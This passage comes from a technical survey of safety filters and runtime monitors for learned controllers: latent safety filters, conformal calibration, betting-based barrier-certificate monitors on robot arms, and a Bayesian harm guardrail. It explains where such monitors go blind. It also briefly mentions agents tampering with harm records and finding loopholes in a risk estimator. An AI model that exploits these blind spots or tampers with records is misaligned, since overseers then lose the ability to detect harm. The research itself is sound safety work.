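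To check whether the latent contained the obstacle, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differ only in the obstacle's position, which makes the same action hazardous in one and safe in the other. The two latents in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as the latents of hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter gave both scenes the same verdict every time, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

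### Margins for what the encoder leaves out

Control theorists had already asked when a safety proof about latents also covers the real system. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it, so one unsafe state rules out every state that shares its latent. They then add a margin of Lγ/α for errors in the latent dynamics. Here γ is the largest gap between the latent's predicted and true motion, L is how steeply the safety measure changes with the latent, and α limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set.

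In the paper's example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. With γ = 1, L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller must enforce a minimum distance of 5. This works because the encoder retains the vehicles' relative position, and safety here depends only on that.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows what happens when the encoder discards such a quantity. A cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 metres to either side, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In two runs, the pole starts in the same position, but one cart is at rest in the middle of the track and the other is 1.5 metres off centre and rolling outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latents and the controller's forces are identical throughout, but the second cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, while the first leaves at the opposite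 end after 9.0 seconds. A monitor that reads only latents and forces therefore cannot distinguish the runs, even if it stores the entire history. Checking the latent model's prediction error doesn't help, because it is the same in both runs.

Mootz and colleagues therefore add a second margin, the fiber defect. Let h(x) be a measure of true safety that is negative when x is unsafe, and choose a reference state x_z on each fiber. The defect is

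D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)],

where sup denotes the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) over all states x on the fiber that the system can reach. If the latent certificate never overstates the safety of the reference state, true safety is at least the certificate's value minus D(z). A certificate of 0.5 with a defect of 0.4 still guarantees a true safety of 0.1, but with a defect of 0.8 it guarantees nothing useful. If the discarded quantity dies out by itself, the defect can stay small. In the worst case, the discarded quantity grows without limit and safety falls with it, so no certificate on the latent exists.

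Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The loss reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, although the model error was, if anything, larger. The two margins left room for a useful guarantee with 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss, and with none of the 29 they could evaluate that were trained without it. A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that the latent kept the safety information. These encoders read the true state instead of images. The estimates also came from samples, so they can be used to diagnose an encoder but not to certify it.

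### Counting overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state. Engineers often have only logged transitions, each with an observation, an action and a label, "safe" or "hazard". If h is just this label, one contaminated fiber makes the defect 1, whether that fiber contains one hazard or a thousand, so engineers can't use the defect to rank encoders. *Measuring the Conservatism* replaces the defect with a quantity engineers can count.

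Two images practically never produce exactly the same latent, so the researchers group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is an example with three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Verdict if the filter must miss nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 2 | Refuse |
| C | 10 | 8 | Refuse |

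Cells B and C contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and misses no hazards must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including any safe transitions there. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap, and a filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

If the filter also accepted cell B, false alarms would fall from 40% to 10%, but it would miss two of the ten hazards. The overlap does not account for such trade-offs. One more hazard in cell A would raise the overlap from 40% to 100%.

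The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% with a single huge cell and zero with a separate cell for every transition, so it is only useful for comparing encoders at a similar resolution. It also doesn't limit the accuracy of a trained classifier, which can give different outputs within a cell and is forced into an error only when latents are exactly equal.

### The same bound on misses at a different price

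UNISafe, covered in the previous section, calibrated its threshold on familiar runs, which limited false alarms. The maze filters instead use conformal prediction to calibrate theirs on known hazards, which limits misses. A classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above the threshold. The researchers took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes to set it. For a permitted miss rate δ and n hazards, the threshold is the kth lowest hazard score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With δ = 2%, δ(n + 1) is 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, so the threshold is the 11th lowest score. A new hazard gets through only if it scores below the threshold, and the probability of that is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

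The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The encoder and the classifier were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration hazards.
- The new hazard is exchangeable with them.
- There are at least 1/δ − 1 calibration hazards, which is 49 for δ = 2%.

The bound is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate. The researchers turn this bound into one on leaving the recoverable states by also assuming that the system starts in a recoverable state, that its dynamics are deterministic and that braking keeps it recoverable. The last assumption is easy to satisfy in this maze. In all 2,500 cases they checked, the ball came to a stop and touched nothing afterwards.

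The guarantee does not require a good encoder. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a warning system that learns from people who stop unsafe runs. Its miss rate is guaranteed however poor the classifier is. Random scores would satisfy this guarantee too, but at δ = 2% the filter would then refuse about 98% of all actions, safe or not.

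Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off with a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice. One filter had only a colour camera, so it couldn't tell whether the bottle was empty. The other also had a touch sensor in the gripper. Before calibration, the world model without touch assigned a spill probability of less than 20% to more than half of the movements that went on to cause a spill. After calibration to a permitted miss rate of 12%, both filters let through 14% of the spills in 50 trials. But when the bottle was empty, the filter without touch intervened unnecessarily in 82% of the trials, compared with 40% for the one with touch.

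### Three ways to use the safety labels

The maze experiment compares three designs. In the first, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns to recognise hazards from the planner's latent. In the second, the labels are also used to train the world model, which encourages the planner's encoder to keep information that predicts hazards. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone and is used only by the filter. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explores filters built on existing vision networks, which can serve as the separate encoder.

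All three filters used the same kind of small classifier and the same 2% limit. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, in which 17% of transitions were hazards.

| | Planner's latent | Labels in world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (100 groups of latents, 9 of actions) | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Obstacle hazards missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
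| Scene pairs with both verdicts correct | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |

The ranking by overlap stayed nearly the same with half or twice as many groups of latents, and the separate encoder always had by far the lowest overlap. As the theorem predicts, all three filters missed about 2% of hazards, but the one with the separate encoder raised about half as many false alarms. Its advantage was larger under stricter limits and disappeared when the limit was 20%.

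The 2% is an average over all hazards, most of which presumably involved walls, since the filter missed obstacle hazards so much more often. The filter on the planner's latent missed 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the obstacle. For an agent that avoids walls but still runs into obstacles, the conditional miss rate would therefore be closer to 15% than to 2%. The shared encoder makes such an agent more plausible, because a planner that works from this latent has no information it could use to steer around the obstacle.

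The researchers then ran the same planner with each filter for 150 episodes. In 109 of them, the ball could reach the goal without having to get past the obstacle. The first two columns below cover these 109 episodes, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped without reaching the goal | Wall contacts | Obstacle contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
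| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in world model's training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state, for reference | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter, and contacts of both kinds fell from 48% of episodes to about 7%. That is still more than the 4% and 1% of the other two designs, which mostly avoided contacts by stopping the ball. If contacts were very harmful and standing still were safe, the second design would be the best of the three as tested. The experiment used only one threshold level, so we can't tell how many goals the ball would reach with the separate encoder if a stricter threshold lowered the contact rate to 1%.

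### How far one maze carries

The impossibility proof and the overlap theorem apply to any encoder, but the ranking of the designs comes from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The task also favors a separate encoder, because the obstacle is plainly visible and the world model happens to discard it.

The separate encoder has a different architecture from the planner's, produces 20 numbers instead of 192, and also learned to predict braking time. Some of its advantage may come from these differences rather than from being separate. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, but 16% when it received the separate encoder's latent. Since the true state contains all the relevant information, the false alarm rate must also depend on how easily a small classifier can use that information.

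I would be especially cautious about concluding that safety labels in a shared encoder don't help. In the cart experiment by Mootz and colleagues, adding a safety loss to a shared encoder worked very well. That loss had ten times the weight of the latent-dynamics loss, and its target was the cart's exact position. In the maze experiment, the label loss had a weight of one, and its target was only "safe" or "hazard". A different weight or a more informative target might have kept the obstacle in the planner's latent.

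Using a separate encoder also removes only one of the things that the agent and monitor can share. Here, the separate encoder received the same images as the planner's encoder and was trained on the same episodes. The researchers didn't test it with different lighting or an obstacle of another colour, and either change could impair both encoders at once.

The filter was calibrated on hazards from random actions but has to judge the planner's proposals, so the exchangeability assumption fails as soon as the planner takes over. The researchers leave this to future work. The contact rates don't show whether the 2% bound held for the planner, because the bound applies to each hazardous proposal and an episode can contain up to 60 proposals. Engineers could calibrate on hazards that the planner proposes in simulation, but they would have to collect new ones whenever they retrain the planner.

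## Testing during operation whether a safety certificate still holds: robot arms

The maze filters' 2% limit came from hazards that researchers had collected before the planner took over, and nothing in the running system would have shown that the limit no longer applied. Engineers can test some other guarantees while the system runs, including the barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that proves the system never leaves the safe region under a given policy.

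### What a barrier certificate proves

In the definition that Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) use in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, B(x) is at least 0 in every state where the system may start and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least 0, the policy may let it fall only slowly:

dB/dt ≥ −B(x)

The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it has to fall, so it never becomes negative. Suppose the warehouse robot is 2 metres from a shelf, and B is the distance in metres. The condition lets the robot approach at up to 2 metres per second at 2 metres, but at no more than 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. After t seconds, the distance is at least 2e^(−t) metres, which is always positive. This B works only if the robot can change its speed instantly. If it needs time to brake, B must also depend on its speed.

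For a robot arm with many joints, nobody can guess a suitable B, so researchers train a neural network to serve as B. They sample states, measure how far the network violates each condition there, and adjust it to reduce the average violation. The same training can adjust the policy, so that policy and certificate fit each other. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) warn in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that even zero violation at all the sampled states is only statistical evidence, because the conditions must also hold between the samples.

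A certificate may no longer hold after someone retrains the policy, because how fast B falls depends on where the policy's action takes the system. It may also fail if the system starts to move differently; *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of payloads and wind for a flying robot. A new obstacle can also invalidate a certificate, because a state where B is positive may now be unsafe.

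### Betting against the certificate

If chance affects the motion, a certificate can only limit the probability of leaving the safe region. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with the opposite sign, in which a high B means danger. B is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value at the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever leaving the safe region is then at most B's starting value. If B starts at 0.05, the system has at least a 95% chance of never leaving.

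Their monitor tests the condition on the expected value. It doesn't count how often B rises, since a valid certificate allows many rises as long as the average change is not positive. Imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every step that B will rise. If B changes by δ, the bettor's capital is multiplied by

1 + λδ

The bettor must choose λ, the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/B before seeing δ. Since B cannot fall below 0, the upper limit keeps the capital from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, δ is zero or negative on average, so no betting strategy has an expected profit. A large capital is therefore evidence against the certificate. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) survey this way of measuring evidence in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

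The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm in one run. If the certificate is valid, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of such an alarm is at most α. Jean Ville worked with binary sequences in 1939, but his result holds much more generally, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes.

A bettor who stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/α is still following a betting strategy, so the expected final capital is still at most 1. If the bettor reaches 1/α with probability p, the expected final capital is at least p/α. Therefore p/α ≤ 1, and p ≤ α.

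The bound covers the whole run, so an operator can check the capital after every step and stop at any time. Repeating an ordinary test, by contrast, raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

In this example, α = 0.1, so the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 10. The bettor bets the maximum, λ = 1/B, if B rose in the previous step, and otherwise bets nothing.

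| Step | B before | B after | λ | Capital multiplied by | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 8.3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

The alarm goes off after step 8, when B is 0.70 and the system is still in the safe region. A bettor who always bet the maximum would have lost half the capital in step 1 and would have only 7 by now. Cao and colleagues' own rule is similar. It bets more when recent changes in B have been mostly upwards, and nothing when their weighted sum is negative.

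The guarantee applies to each run separately, because the capital resets to 1 at the start of every run. With α = 0.1, a robot that does 1,000 runs a day could have 100 false alarms a day. If this is too many, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the runs, but that raises the threshold and delays alarms.

### Valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues first tested the monitor on small simulated systems. They knew whether each certificate was valid, either from a proof or from a state that violated the condition. They used 1,000 starting states with 1,000 runs each, up to 400 steps per run, and α = 5%. The table gives the share of starting states from which the alarm went off in more than 5% of runs.

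| System | Certificate | Adaptive bets | Always the maximum bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional random system | Valid | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator, with a disturbance from step 100 | Invalid | 82% | 18% |
| Another oscillator, with learned policy and certificate | Invalid from the start | 79% | 24% |

With adaptive bets, the highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%, well below the limit. But the alarms for invalid certificates were slow. In the disturbed oscillator, the capital typically settled just above the threshold from about step 300, some 200 steps after the disturbance began. The other oscillator also needed about 300 steps. When the researchers cut the runs to 100 steps, there were no alarms in either system.

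An alarm also doesn't mean the system is in danger. The disturbed oscillator never left the safe region in a million runs, although the alarm went off in 47% of them. These alarms correctly indicated an invalid certificate, but a veto that acted on them would have stopped the system needlessly every time. The oscillator with the learned policy left the safe region in 43% of runs. Stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so the monitor missed about half of the exits.

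### Robot arms with pushes and rotated commands

The robot tests used π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In simulation, it had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate, or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a certificate on 20 normal runs and 120 artificial unsafe states, then left it unchanged.

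The researchers introduced six faults. Four rotated the policy's horizontal commands, so that an arm told to move forward might move sideways or backwards, and one of these also suppressed small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. There were 30 runs for each fault. At an alarm, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its brakes. The table also includes an updated policy. To produce it, they used three further runs to estimate how the faulty arm responded to commands, then adjusted the commands to compensate.

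| Fault | Exits without a stop | Exits with a stop at the alarm | Exits with the updated policy | Tasks completed: no stop / stop / updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 23 |
| Rotation by 137° | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 9 |
| Rotation by 180° | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 11 |
| Rotation by 90°, small movements suppressed | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 / 10 / 20 |
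| Push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 18 |
| All 180 runs | 83 | 19 | 1 | 12 / 10 / 101 |

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 exits. It also prevented the arm from completing two tasks, a low number mostly because the faulty arm rarely completed any. No alarms went off in 30 runs without a fault. In one run with the wine bottle and commands rotated by 180°, the arm left the workspace at step 206 without the stop, but with it, the alarm went off at step 154 and the arm stayed inside.

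This is good evidence that the alarm can come early enough to be useful, but the researchers compared it with not stopping the arm at all. The workspace was a simple box and the arm's position was known exactly, so a rule that stopped the arm near the edge might have done as well or better. The researchers didn't report testing such a rule on the arm.

Many of the 19 remaining exits happened quickly. When the arm was opening the drawer under the 25-newton push, or moving the bowl with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, it left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. At 20 steps per second, that is just under two seconds, often too little time to gather enough evidence.

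These results already used a threshold that was low at the start and rose to 1/α by the end of the run. A low early threshold produces faster alarms, but weakens the guarantee. With α = 0.1, the options were as follows:

| Threshold from start to end of run | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Exits with the stop | Share of the 83 exits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 rising to 10 | 27% | 19 | 23% |
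| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 | 48% |
| 540 falling to 10 | 10% | 65 | 78% |

The last column has no guaranteed limit. Like conformal prediction calibrated on familiar runs, Ville's inequality limits false alarms and not misses.

### Why the alarm needs time

Better betting can shorten the delay only up to a point. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, every test of this kind needs on average at least

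ln(1/α) / KL

observations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average observation provides against the closest distribution that the hypothesis allows. For normally distributed changes in B whose average is d standard deviations above zero, KL is d²/2. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the minimum is about 18 steps. With d = 0.1, it is about 460, more than the 300 steps of a robot run. Successive changes in B on a real arm are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the delay grows as the violation gets smaller.

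The betting rule also limits when the alarm can go off. As long as B only rises, the cap on λ keeps the capital from exceeding B's current value divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.05 and the threshold is 10, the alarm can't go off before B reaches 0.5. With the same threshold and a starting value above 0.1, B can rise steadily to 1, the edge of the safe region, without an alarm.

More fundamentally, each observation arrives only after the action has taken effect. The test can detect that an arm has been responding wrongly for some time and stop its next action. It can't veto a fatal first action, but a shield or safety filter can if its model is right. Even a valid certificate allows some exits, and the test should not raise an alarm before those, since the certificate still holds.

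### Faults that the readings don't show

The certificates for the robot arm take 134 exact values from the simulator as input, including joint and object positions. All six faults changed how the arm moved, and these values showed the change directly. A real robot would have to estimate many of them from its sensors. Cao and colleagues leave partly observable systems to future work.

A sensor error can hide a violation from this test, just as the water tank's faulty level sensor hid an overflow from the shield. If glare keeps a camera's estimate of the hand's position constant while the hand drifts left, δ is zero and the capital stays the same, whatever the bet. An out-of-distribution monitor might detect the glare.

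The monitor can miss a new obstacle even with perfect position readings. If the certificate's inputs don't include the obstacle, B changes as it always did while the robot drives towards it. The expected-value condition still holds, so the test passes. The certificate no longer meets the requirement that B be at least 1 in every unsafe state, but the monitor doesn't test this.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair certificates for this case in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. They change the certificate, and if necessary the policy, only near the obstacle, then check that the new part fits the old one. On four simulated systems, this worked for all five obstacles, which were added one at a time, and most repairs after the first took 10 to 90 seconds. Retraining from scratch took about 20 minutes for the first obstacle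 on three of the systems, and did not succeed within two hours in any other reported case. But the method depends on the robot's perception system to detect the obstacle, so a missed obstacle never triggers a repair.

### Retraining policy and certificate together

Yu and colleagues use a monitor to collect training data. In one test, a simulated delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. Whenever the drone entered an unsafe state or violated a condition of its certificate, the monitor recorded the state. The researchers then retrained the policy and the certificate together on these states.

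Retraining cut the share of time the drone spent in unsafe states from 6.0% to 0.9%. Retraining on unsafe states alone cut it only to 3.4%, so the certificate's early warnings provided useful extra data. The share of time during which the certificate met its limit on how fast B may fall rose from 45% to 91%, but a certificate that violates a condition 9% of the time doesn't prove that the drone is safe. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee a correct policy, and that retraining could in principle make the policy worse.

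Joint retraining can also leave the monitor with almost nothing to detect. Cao and colleagues retrained both networks for the oscillator with the learned policy. The share of runs that left the safe region fell from 43% to 0.04%, and the monitor no longer raised any alarms. About 400 in a million runs still left the safe region, and the monitor missed all of them, so its conditional miss rate rose from about 53% to 100% even though the system had become far safer.

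A valid certificate allows a few exits, so the new one may still be correct despite those that remain. The absence of alarms doesn't prove that it is correct, because the policy and the certificate learned from the same recorded runs and can share a blind spot. The test examines only the states that the new policy visits, so it can reveal a shared blind spot only after the system enters a situation within it and stays there long enough.

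## A predictor that estimates the probability of harm: the Bayesian guardrail

The certificate test for robot arms detects a wrong model only after the arm has started to misbehave. A veto could instead allow for errors in its model before it lets an action through. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that does this by using many theories of how the world works. A predictor with no goals of its own estimates how probable each theory is given the data. The guardrail then chooses cautiously among the plausible theories and rejects an action if its probability of harm under the chosen theory exceeds a threshold.

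Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the right expert. Relying on the committee's highest harm estimate is safe because it is never below the right expert's, but a single expert with unfounded fears could then block every action. The guardrail therefore also considers how plausible each theory is, given the data. Developers don't have to write down a safety rule, but they need data that contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce such data to future work.

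### Three theories and one action

A theory τ assigns a probability to every possible observation. It also gives a probability of harm in each context x, which here means the current state and the proposed action. Each theory starts with a weight, its prior P(τ). Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the weight after seeing the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Suppose the warehouse has a new floor coating, and the robot proposes to drive between the shelves at 1.5 metres per second. The predictor assigns equal priors to three theories. So far, the robot has braked gently twice without slipping.

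| Theory of the floor | Chance of no slip when braking gently | Posterior after two brakings without a slip | Harm probability of the action | Posterior × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grip | 0.9 | 64% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Slightly slippery | 0.6 | 29% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Very slippery | 0.3 | 7% | 60% | 4.3% |

The average harm probability, weighted by the posteriors, is the sum of the last column, about 6.4%. A guardrail that used this average with a 10% threshold would let the robot proceed. If the floor is in fact very slippery, proceeding has a 60% chance of causing harm.

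Bengio and colleagues define two more cautious estimates. One, the cautious-theory rule, uses the harm probability of the theory with the highest product in the last column. That probability is 60% here, so the guardrail blocks the action.

The plausible-set rule ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm probability among them as its estimate. "Very slippery" stays in the set only if α is at most 0.07. With α = 0.05, the estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action, but with α = 0.1, the estimate is 5% and the robot drives.

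Five more gentle brakings without a slip would reduce the posterior of "very slippery" to about 0.04%. The cautious-theory rule and the plausible-set rule with α = 0.05 would then both permit the action.

### If the data are independent

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the true theory τ* describes. Let τ̃ be the theory that the cautious-theory rule picks. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, there comes a point after which

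P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

always holds. From then on, the guardrail never underestimates the harm of any action.

The proof starts from a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. It implies that the posterior of the true theory converges to 1, so eventually it exceeds the posterior of every other theory. Write w for a theory's posterior and h for its harm probability. Then

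w(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*).

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing by w(τ*) gives the result.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Otherwise, no amount of data can raise its posterior.
- The theories form a finite or countable list. Doob's theorem allows exceptions with a total prior of zero, and on such a list no theory with a positive prior can be one of them.
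- No two theories give the same probabilities to all observations, because data can't separate theories that do.
- The observations are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. On average, each observation raises the log of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, the same quantity that determined how quickly the certificate test could raise an alarm. If two theories differ only about what happens in dim light, and the robot rarely works in dim light, this average is tiny. Bad luck can also mislead the guardrail early on. On a very slippery floor, the robot would brake gently seven times in a row without slipping about once in 4,600 tries, and the cautious-theory rule would then estimate the probability of harm at 1% instead of 60%.

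### If the data depend on the agent

An agent's earlier actions influence what it observes later, so its observations are not independent, and the posterior of the true theory may never converge to 1. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result that, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p\*(z). Here p\*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory, and m(z) is its average probability under all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Since z occurs with probability p\*(z), the expected factor is

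Σ p\*(z) × m(z)/p\*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

W therefore behaves like the bettor's capital in the certificate test, which isn't expected to grow when the certificate is valid. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

The plausible set contains every theory whose posterior is at least α. If α is less than δ × P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every step. Whenever the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is at least the true probability. This result no longer requires independent data or distinct theories, but the true theory must still be on a countable list and have a positive prior.

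Choosing δ as small as possible gives a lower bound on the probability that the estimate is at least the true harm probability:

1 − α/P(τ\*)

In the warehouse, every theory has a prior of 1/3, so the bound is 85% for α = 0.05 and 70% for α = 0.1. If α is at least as large as the true theory's prior, the bound is zero or negative and gives no information, since no probability is below zero.

The 85% applies across possible histories of data, not across the actions within one history. In some of the remaining 15% of histories, the true theory may drop out of the set, and the guardrail may repeatedly miss the same kind of harm.

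The bound also gets harder to use as the number of theories grows. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below about 0.001 for the bound to be positive. If the prior halves with each bit needed to write a theory down, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and α must be even smaller. The set can then include extremely implausible theories, and a single one that predicts harm is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

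### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each of the ten arms has ten features, each either 0 or 1, that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1 for that arm, and random noise changes the reward from one turn to the next.

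If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with the same prior. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward under its posterior, and the guardrails estimate harm from the same posterior. The table shows results over 10,000 episodes for various harm thresholds and includes a reference guardrail that knew the true theory.

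| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True theory, for reference | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, where it generally earned less than the reference |
| Cautious theory | Few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at high thresholds, because it rejected almost every arm |
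| Plausible set, medium α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because it rarely rejected an arm |

Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at a threshold of 10%, because the threshold applies to each turn separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. The chain of four decisions in the section on shields had the same problem.

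Raising α at first increased the reward, since the agent could take more risks. At a threshold of 10%, a very high α lowered the reward again because too many episodes ended early. The cautious-theory rule prevented most deaths, even though its theorem doesn't apply here because the data depend on the agent and two hidden lists can produce the same rewards. With a medium α, the plausible-set rule did better than the simple average on both deaths and reward in some settings, and worse on both in others. The guardrail rejects almost everything when α is small enough for a guarantee.

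In a second test, the agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes without a guardrail or explosions. Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, the theoretical bound on this frequency is negative, but the estimate was high enough much more often than the bound requires.

The good overall figure came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low. This is probably because an arm is dangerous only if its features match the hidden list unusually well, and such an arm will usually match a wrong guess at the list less well.

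Here again, the average is good but the miss rate is high on the inputs that matter. The result doesn't measure the conditional miss rate for the reward-seeking agent, though, because that agent doesn't choose at random. Sharing a posterior may even help in this game, because if the posterior makes a dangerous arm look unrewarding, the guardrail underestimates its harm but the agent is also less likely to choose it.

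### Where the guardrail can be blind

The bandit satisfies the theorem's main conditions by design. The true hidden list is one of the 1,024 candidates, an explosion is easy to define, and a computer can calculate the posterior by checking every candidate. Each of these conditions can fail in a warehouse.

**The true theory may be missing.** Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that it favours heads and one that it favours tails to the same degree. The posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each wrong theory. In other cases with independent data, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth overall, but these can still be wrong about a rare hazard. If every theory of the water tank assumes that at most 2 litres per second flow in, even the most cautious one will underestimate the risk after the repair.

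**The harm variable may be wrong.** A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the system records harm predict the same data as long as the recording works, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same as the ratio of their priors. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory of recorded harm. With a small enough α, the plausible set is very likely to contain both theories until the first failure. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful. It loses this protection once the recording has failed, and never has it for harms that nobody thought to record.

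**The approximation may be poor.** No computer can calculate a posterior over all theories of a warehouse, so developers would train a neural network to estimate it. Finding the plausible set is harder still, and a search that misses the most cautious theory gives too low an estimate of the risk. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, as an agent did with the Atari blocker in Road Runner.

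An exact Bayesian predictor would handle missing data better than most learned monitors. If the agent has never entered a certain aisle, no evidence has lowered the weight of theories that predict harm there relative to otherwise identical theories that don't. With a small α, missing data therefore leads to false alarms rather than misses.

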